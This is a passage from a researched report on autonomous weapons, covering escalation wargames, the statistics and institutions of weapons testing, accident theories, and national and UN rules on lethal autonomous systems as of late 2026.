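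The CSIS experiment could not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS says its results run counter to that view. Purple State had AI in both versions of the game, so the comparison was between known and unknown AI. CSIS recommends adding a group that faces a rival with no AI. With 29 players, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The players had time to discuss every move, so their decisions are weak evidence about a clash that is over before anyone can meet. The result about unknown AI is more useful, because real governments rarely know what their rivals' software can do.

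A more recent game put players in the position of China's top military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article by Joshua Keating (2026), who took part, describes how the players considered switching on an AI system that would coordinate the fleet's defences and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. They switched it on but required a person to approve each shot. The organizers' script had the system malfunction anyway and kill Americans, and the two countries came close to war. Because the malfunction was scripted, the game is not evidence of how likely one is. Every group of players kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

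In these games, people decided how to use imagined machines. A direct test of the patrol boat problem would need one side's actual weapon software to react to the other's, and none of the games included that.

### Speed and deterrence

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarizes a talk in which Horowitz considered the speed of autonomous weapons separately from the loss of human control over battlefield choices.

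Giving up control of weapons can deter an opponent. In a 2019 paper that Keating's article recounts, Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to pass. Soviet leaders might have turned their ships around, but only if they believed that Kennedy could not hold the machines back and if the machines made no mistakes. During the real crisis, American depth charges struck a Soviet submarine, and its captain, out of contact with Moscow, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Machines might have handled such an ambiguous encounter worse than people did.

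Fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner, as Horowitz pointed out in NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may prepare to use nuclear weapons earlier, for example by planning to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack or by giving local commanders permission in advance.

Horowitz's 2026 article sets out several reasonable replies to this. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of conventional defeat. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are more confident that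 they could retaliate after a first strike.

Some restraint seems likely in conventional forces too. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects the risk of escalation to lead senior American policymakers to limit the use of fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A forecast of restraint is less reliable for a state that is losing.

### Lost machines and lost lives

Losing a drone may provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

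The same cases show the drawback, which is that more people will be willing to shoot down a drone if doing so provokes little reaction. In RAND's game, the attacks on an unmanned ship and unmanned aircraft came just before the sinking of a manned submarine. RAND also suggested that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. Drones therefore make a crisis safer only if the smaller reaction to each attack outweighs the larger number of attacks, and a few incidents aren't enough to tell whether it does.

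No war is publicly known to have begun because autonomous systems reacted to each other. This is reassuring only if opposing systems have often met in crises. Even if they had met in 30 crises, each with a 5 percent chance of war, there would still be about a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) that none led to war. The real number of such meetings is unknown and probably small, because most drones still attack only targets that a person has picked.

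### Does risking fewer soldiers make war easier to start?

A government might also start a war deliberately because fewer of its own soldiers would be in danger. This is the main worry of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who add that a weaker country unable to kill the attacker's soldiers might retaliate with terrorism or assassinations. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and the public would find it harder to learn what happened. The researchers' main proposal is to require a substantial number of human soldiers alongside the machines.

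Ukraine offers little support for the broad version of this argument. Russia invaded with a large army in February 2022, well before AI-guided drones were common. It has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so casualties may restrain an authoritarian government less than the argument assumes. Drones have not removed soldiers from the battlefield either. Both armies still need infantry to hold ground, and drones kill many of them.

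The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that drones make individual attacks easier to order. Russia regularly sends large numbers of long-range drones against Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine uses drones to strike refineries deep inside Russia. Neither country risks pilots in these attacks. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied intending to attack Poland. Sending 20 crewed bombers would have been far more dangerous for both sides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect small clashes like this between well-matched opponents, though the one over Poland did not escalate.

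In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days. According to Keating's article, this was probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-augmented weapons. It is hard to say whether drones made either government more willing to fight, because both also used crewed aircraft and the crisis had begun with a terrorist attack in Kashmir, but the use of drones did not prevent a ceasefire.

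This argument also depends only partly on autonomy. A remotely piloted drone keeps its pilot as safe as an autonomous drone would, but autonomy would let a government send many more machines than it has pilots.

### Armed groups

Cheap drones also give armed groups a way to start an exchange of fire between states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries, and they consider further spread inevitable. A group may want the escalation that both governments are trying to avoid, and it has no hotline to either of them. A defensive system can shoot down the group's drone without identifying who sent it, but a system that also struck back would need to identify the sender.

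In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded five days later by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that it linked to such militias and to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it did not attack Iran itself.

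## Can testing and good organisation make them safe enough?

Tests can show fairly quickly whether a drone usually hits the truck its pilot marked, but showing that a weapon almost never attacks the wrong thing takes tens of thousands of trials, and engineers usually change the software before anyone could finish them. Good organisation can partly make up for this by finding faults early and correcting them. Researchers disagree about whether that depends mostly on the unit operating a weapon or on how a company designed it years before.

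### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p in each engagement. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

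If a weapon completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in all.

The table also gives the cost if every trial uses up a drone, first for an $800 FPV drone with a guidance module and then for a $100,000 Switchblade.

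| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Cost with FPV drones | Cost with Switchblades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent | $2,400 | $300,000 |
| 30 | 10 percent | $24,000 | $3 million |
| 300 | 1 percent | $240,000 | $30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | $2.4 million | $300 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | $24 million | $3 billion |

Testers can save money by stopping a drone just before impact and using it again, but they still have to fly all the trials. In Brave1's test of guidance modules, each company had three attempts. A module that usually misses could still have hit the target vehicle all three times.

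Measuring a drone's hit rate is much easier than measuring its rate of rare mistakes. If a drone hits about 75 percent of the time, 72 flights are enough to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. An army can therefore learn in a week that a drone is useful and still know almost nothing about those mistakes.

A test could easily miss such mistakes. In 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 coalition sorties. If every sortie carried the same risk, a test with 10,000 friendly flights would have had a 61 percent chance of ending without a shootdown.

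### Conditions, updates and groups

The trials must also be a fair sample of the engagements the weapon will be used in. If 3,000 of the 30,000 trials take place in snow and all succeed, the highest plausible failure rate in snow is one in 1,000. If none take place in snow, the test puts no limit on the failure rate there. This matters because distribution shift causes many of these systems' failures.

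US law requires weapons to pass field tests "under realistic combat conditions", but such conditions are hard to arrange. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes sea tests of the Aegis air defence system in which threats came only from a predictable area. When other aircraft left that area, the crew knew a test was about to start. The crew of the Vincennes had no such warning and was also fighting gunboats.

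Strictly, each software update resets the count of trials. A team that runs 1,000 trials a day and updates its software every week never gets past 7,000 trials on one version, enough only to show a failure rate below about one in 2,300. Engineers can reuse earlier results if they know that an update affected just one function. That is difficult to establish with a neural network, because retraining can make it get pictures wrong that it used to get right. Software that kept learning in the field would be even harder to test, since it could change after every flight.

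If each drone in a group of ten can be searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact, the group has 5¹⁰ possible combinations of states, or nearly 10 million. Most are surely harmless, but testers don't know in advance which ones aren't. Flying 50 identical drones on the same afternoon also doesn't count as 50 independent trials, because a single fault or a change in the light could affect all of them.

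Simulation lets engineers run thousands of trials overnight, repeat a near miss with one detail changed, and stage collisions that nobody would risk with real aircraft. It is better for finding faults than for ruling them out, because 30,000 runs without a failure put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate only in that simulation. If the programmers left out the glare of the sun on wet roads, engineers won't discover that glare interferes with the camera, however many runs they do.

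Testers can also look for failures by having people play the enemy. In a day, the Marines who sneaked up on DARPA's robot exposed a weakness that thousands of people walking past it normally might never have revealed. This kind of testing finds faults that engineers can fix, though it doesn't produce a failure rate. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon spend more on it.

### Slow tests, quick tests and tests in combat

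The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting, went through years of testing but was in service only briefly. After commanders reported an urgent need in 2011, the US Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012. The helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it. Steckler, who recounts this history, doesn't give the causes of the accidents, so it is unclear whether better tests would have prevented them.

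Rushing doesn't always save time. The manufacturer of THAAD, an American missile defence system, won its contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995. After years of failures, it told Congress that it had rushed development and that its quality control had been poor. The Army did not field THAAD until 2008.

The Switchblade's initial tests, by contrast, were too limited to prepare it for Russia's sophisticated jamming, according to Steckler, and it performed badly in Ukraine. The testers could have known about the jamming, which had been a familiar problem in eastern Ukraine since 2014.

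Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from an average of one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. Much of the testing then happens in combat, and units stop using whatever doesn't work. Combat is at least as realistic as any test range, and it quickly shows how well systems resist jamming, how long their batteries last and how often they hit their targets.

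Combat use provides much poorer evidence about strikes on the wrong targets. If 1 percent of the roughly 9,000 drones that Ukraine uses each day carried the same guidance module, 30,000 flights would take about 11 months, and the developers would have changed the software many times by then. Crews would also have to recognise each failure. A pilot can see that a drone missed a truck, but may never learn that a truck it hit belonged to a farmer. Failures during combat testing can also kill people.

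### Failed trials in 2025 and 2026

Two accidents with American drone boats show how faults arise when separate products have to work together. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat had stalled during a Navy test off California in July. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies made the other. In the video, the moving boat approaches at high speed and rides up after hitting a wave, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

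Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical treatment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Each company could have tested its own product carefully and still missed such a breakdown. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The unit gave no public reason, so the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

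These trials at least revealed the problems before a war. More worryingly, the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. If fixing a fault requires a new design, every boat already built may have that fault.

In July 2026 the Army held a ten-day mock battle, part of a series called Project Convergence, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. The Wall Street Journal's account, relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, describes temperatures of nearly 43 degrees Celsius, overheated servers and batteries that would not recharge. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and wrapped them around faulty antennas. Strong wind carried some drones behind rocky peaks, where operators lost contact with them. To save batteries and avoid losing aircraft, soldiers flew drones for no more than half their maximum flight time.

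AI tools sped up the analysis of intelligence and the choice of targets. But the drones weren't fully autonomous, and no AI helped their operators fly them, so the exercise showed little about how often autonomous software makes mistakes. The equipment failed for simpler reasons, which an afternoon of testing a prototype in the desert might have revealed.

### The Pentagon's smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most of their own tests. DOT&E reviews their plans and results, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

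In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the savings at more than $300 million a year. It cited an internal review that had found the office doing redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

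The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut and 30 after it. Other accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 82 civilians at work, while a letter of protest to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 authorised posts. The group that oversaw land weapons fell from 19 posts to four, and the group for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to three.

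The office also oversaw fewer programs in 2025, 173, down from 265 the year before. Each civilian post still covered nearly six programs, up from about three, by GAO's count of posts. Some of the remaining staff had to cover unfamiliar kinds of weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but raised the risk that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented faults.

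The gap is widest where autonomous weapons are most likely to appear. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying and prototyping weapons. Warren's letter quotes GAO's concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly give DOT&E authority over these projects.

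Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026 it had removed all its public annual reports from its website, according to Warren's letter and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). One of those reports was Steckler's source for the end of the MQ-8C.

No weapon is publicly known to have failed because of the cuts. That is weak reassurance after little more than a year, especially since a smaller office will probably find fewer faults to report.

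Because tests can't rule out rare mistakes, someone has to keep watching a system after it enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange monitoring. The sample was also small, since there are more than 300 projects.

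### Normal accidents and reliable crews

Better tests help only if an organisation can act on the results. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in the 1980s, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the theory, no organisation can prevent all accidents in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene.

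Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps spread quickly, but complexity requires people on the spot to decide, because only they understand what is happening. Additional safeguards can also backfire by adding more interacting parts. In 2003, Patriot batteries went on standby as a safeguard, but a later order to get ready caused a missile to launch.

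Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a 1979 false alarm, for example, training data entered a missile warning computer just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. Ding notes that nobody could reasonably have predicted this combination.

Other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as American aircraft carriers, which ran dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. These organisations train constantly, study small failures, and let experienced people doing the work overrule procedures in an emergency.

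The US Navy's submarine force is a common example. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 men aboard. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, a program of strict, documented checks on the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed the program.

That is an impressive record, but a navy can put submarine safety first in peacetime. The physics of water pressure also stays the same, whereas an enemy adapts. Scharre has described Aegis crews as another example of high reliability, because they train hard and test their automatic settings carefully. Yet an Aegis ship, the Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024.

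### Ding's case for looking earlier

Ding argues that both theories start too late, when a weapon is already in service. He looks at how the military bought the software and how contractors wrote it. They have usually followed a "waterfall" model, which moves in order from requirements to design, programming, testing and use. Soldiers and sailors try the product near the end, when major changes are expensive.

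Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. Operators get confusing displays and controls. Developers miss dangers because they don't know how crews will use the system. And by the time testers find a danger, the design is too far advanced to change.

A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the second problem. The system's clock drifted while the computer stayed on, and after about 100 hours it was off by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre. Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already knew about the drift and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to deliver it because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

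To test his theory, Ding chose three accidents that other writers often attribute to complexity or poor training, and looked for evidence that problems in development had preceded them. He added a fourth case in which developers had worked differently. His sources include declassified documents, an archive of discussions about computer risks, and interviews with contractors and military officials.

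| Case | What happened | Ding's evidence about development | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew thought a climbing airliner was descending | In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had pressed for a display of whether altitude was rising or falling | Inexperience, stress, a reused track number |
| Patriot, 2003 | Batteries shot down friendly aircraft | Exercises had exposed poor identification, but nobody had fixed it properly | Little time, complex software, inexperienced crews |
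| John S. McCain, 2017 | A US destroyer turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died | Designers replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on usability | Tired crew, weak training, busy waters |
| Kabul evacuation, 2021 | Flight-planning software broke down under the number of flights, and developers fixed it within 12 hours | An Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed it with constant feedback from users | None needed, as no accident followed |

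The McCain collision is Ding's best case. Crews regularly switched off the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and when the Navy finally asked sailors, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy could have foreseen that problem without a theory of complex systems, and more training would not have replaced the touch screens with mechanical controls.

Official inquiries often give little attention to such causes. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

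Ding shows convincingly that bad development contributed to these accidents. He has less evidence that it mattered more than training or complexity, because all three were usually present. He doesn't compare accident rates either. Plenty of waterfall software may have run for decades without killing anyone, and four American cases can't show how much. Kessel Run's software planned flights and didn't fire weapons. Ding notes that its success covers one mission and that constant updates may be unsuitable for nuclear command systems.

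His main recommendation nevertheless has independent support. In December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers in planning from the start, get continuous input from users, and test repeatedly with digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to Warren's letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

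### What the theories predict for cheap drones

A single FPV drone with a guidance module is unlikely to have a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense. It has few parts, and when it crashes, the drone beside it keeps flying. Perrow's theory becomes more relevant when hundreds of drones share radio frequencies, software and airspace with automatic air defences. The collision off California was a small example, involving two boats and software from several companies.

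High-reliability theory gives less reason to expect safety from drones built in weeks. SUBSAFE relies on slow checks and crews with years of experience. A drone unit in Ukraine may get a new model every few months, and it loses people in combat. Still, people at the front can reject equipment without permission from headquarters, which is one of the habits the theory recommends.

Ding's theory fits Ukraine best. Pilots there can tell developers directly what went wrong, and developers can update the software quickly. By his reasoning, Ukrainian drones should have fewer confusing controls and fewer known but unfixed faults than weapons that took ten years to buy. Nobody has yet tested this prediction by comparing their accident rates.

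But the developers hear mainly from the people who launch the drones. Pilots complain about misses, weak batteries and awkward screens. Civilians hit by mistake have no such contact with the developers. Unless someone investigates the strikes, quick feedback could make a drone much better at hitting targets without making it any better at avoiding the wrong ones.

### When waiting costs more lives

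Steckler argues that for a country fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose a new interceptor drone saves five lives a week by stopping attacks on cities, but has a fault that kills one person a week. Ten weeks of testing would find and fix the fault.

If the interceptor stays useful for 40 weeks before the enemy adapts:

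Field at once: 40 × (5 − 1) = 160 lives saved

Test first: 30 × 5 = 150 lives saved

If it stays useful for ten years, or 520 weeks:

Field at once: 520 × (5 − 1) = 2,080 lives saved

Test first: 510 × 5 = 2,550 lives saved

In this example, testing first becomes the better choice after 50 weeks. Cheap drones often go out of date sooner than that, which gives Ukraine a good reason to test them briefly. The case for fielding at once is even stronger if crews notice the fault themselves. If they found and fixed it after four weeks, the interceptor would save 196 lives in 40 weeks.

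The argument for fielding systems quickly is strong for interceptors that chase attack drones, microphones that detect them, and terminal guidance towards a vehicle that a pilot has chosen. These systems meet an urgent need, and crews can usually see when they fail. A short test is still worthwhile, because a unit that relies on a useless drone may lose people. American soldiers suffered from haste when they received unreliable M16s in Vietnam and untested body armour in the early 2000s.

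The case for using a drone is much weaker when it chooses its own targets where civilians live. The extra benefit is small if a piloted drone with terminal guidance can do most of the same work, and Steckler finds that people still outperform the fully autonomous systems available. The autonomous drone's errors mostly harm people who gain nothing from it, and the crew may never learn of those errors. Software shared by thousands of weapons also needs longer testing, because one fault can appear in all of them at once.

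The argument is weaker still for weapons that a country buys in peacetime and expects to keep for decades. If the US Navy spends another year on drone boats meant for a possible war over Taiwan, the delay will lead to deaths only if the war begins before the boats are ready.

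## What rules govern their use?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The ordinary law of war applies to them, and some countries have added their own rules. In November 2026 the states that had been discussing new rules in Geneva gave themselves two more years to draft them, without deciding whether they would be binding. Many of the proposed limits would address real failures of narrow systems, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance because a software update can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

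### What the law of war demands of an attack

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the main duties as binding custom.

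The duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, since a machine can't owe a duty or stand trial. They can meet those duties only if they can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. For example, an officer might send a munition to destroy any army truck it finds in an area of 25 square kilometres over the next two hours. The officer can't weigh the danger to bystanders without knowing whether the truck will be in an empty field or outside a school. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes that the operator may not know precisely what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when or where.

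Uncertainty alone doesn't make a weapon illegal. Artillery shells land some distance from where the crew aimed them, and the crew can't recall them. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while the officer's information about the target area is still roughly right. The law sets no numerical limit on how much uncertainty an officer may accept, and much of the argument about new rules is over where the limit should be.

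### The United States

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a human in the loop. Developers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as intended. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek the operator's input.

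An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review comes before fielding, with the head of acquisition in place of the head of research. The Directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which include nearly all drones with terminal guidance
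- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by firing at objects in a sudden or mass attack
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels by firing at objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Phalanx fits the second exemption, and a Patriot battery guarding a base probably would too. That exemption covers the kind of system that shot down the Tornado, though there are good reasons to trust supervised defences more than a drone that finds and attacks targets unsupervised.

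Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but it did not replace the Directive. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which the company described in February, still cited the 2023 version, and no later one is publicly known. The Directive is only department policy, so the secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in 2023 requires him to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, and the defence act for 2026 added a duty to report waivers.

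Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further and bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. She introduced it in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, describes that dispute in its account of the Geneva talks. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

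### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an attack. "Final stage" can be interpreted loosely. If a pilot locks on to a truck from 700 metres and the drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour, it hits 25 seconds after the pilot's check. The check is usually still good enough, because the target has not changed. The strikes that Fedorov described in Crimea, with a drone that chose its own targets out of radio contact, are much harder to reconcile with the rule. Perhaps the ministry made an exception for tests.

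Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what that control involves. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said control was important for complying with the law and that states should choose its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On this view, nobody has to approve each strike, and Russia could argue that programming a drone to fly to a particular petrol station is a form of control.

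China has the narrowest definition. In a 2018 position paper it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough force to kill
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop it once it starts
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns by itself, in ways that go beyond what people expected

In a 2022 working paper, China called weapons with these features unacceptable. It said other autonomous weapons could be acceptable if people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the law of war. An army would have little reason to buy a weapon with all five features, so a ban on such weapons would barely restrict China. At the September meeting, China welcomed the agreed text and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone.

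### The text that states agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts adopted a set of "elements of an instrument", officially on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

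The group also agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the agreed description: a combination of weapons and other technology, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The chair's reading of this passage, recorded in another United Nations transcript, is that a system is classified by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If personnel select a particular group of targets, such as one formation, they have made the choice themselves. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The US Directive makes nearly the same distinction.

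An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The chair thought dropping this phrase changed nothing, but EJIL: Talk! disagrees. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack, so the "combination" can differ each time. Equipment that isn't a weapon might then count as part of one and need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

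The definitions give different answers for the systems described earlier:

| System | US Directive | UN text of September 2026 | China's 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | No, because the pilot selects the target | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Unclear, because it normally destroys missiles and not people | No, because the crew can stop it |
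| Harpy, original form | Autonomous | Yes, if its attacks kill people | No, because it attacks only radars |
| V2U, late-2025 variant | Autonomous, if Ukrainian analysts are right | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, because nobody has shown that it learns in use |
| Molniya drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike | Depends on what counts as the target | Depends on whether the tanks at one station are a group that people chose | Probably not, for the same reason as the V2U |

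Agreement on the elements required concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last four terms are the most relevant to the failures of narrow systems, since distribution shift above all makes a weapon unpredictable.

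Some governments that welcomed the text still think it leaves out important questions. France wanted more work on testing, on legal reviews of modified weapons and on whether a system may change the limits of its own mission. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when a modification requires a new review, which may be the most practical question for systems that engineers retrain every week.

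### The review conference in November

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the convention's review conference start negotiations on a set of rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended with a weaker outcome.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate omits the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the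 United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Both the praise and the disappointment are fair, because after more than a decade of talks states have an agreed text to work from and a deadline, but they are not obliged to accept a treaty by then.

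Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC counts 163 states in support. The full Assembly usually votes on such texts in December, with similar totals. A related resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024. These resolutions are not legally binding. In the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, a majority of its 128 members, but decisions there require consensus among all members.

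Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as some observers and former military officials suggest in the Cyprus Mail report. This happened with landmines. After talks under the same convention produced only modest limits in 1996, other states wrote their own treaty banning anti-personnel mines the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 five European countries close to Russia decided to leave. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the convention, and India opposes parallel sets of rules. A treaty without the main producers might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build them in large numbers.

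### Limits on targets, area and time

The most direct way to address mistaken identity is to limit what a weapon may attack. A treaty could restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and incoming missiles. Software would no longer be allowed to target propane tanks at a petrol station, for example. It might still mistake a harvester for a tank, but it would have fewer kinds of object to distinguish, and civilians own few things that transmit like a military radar.

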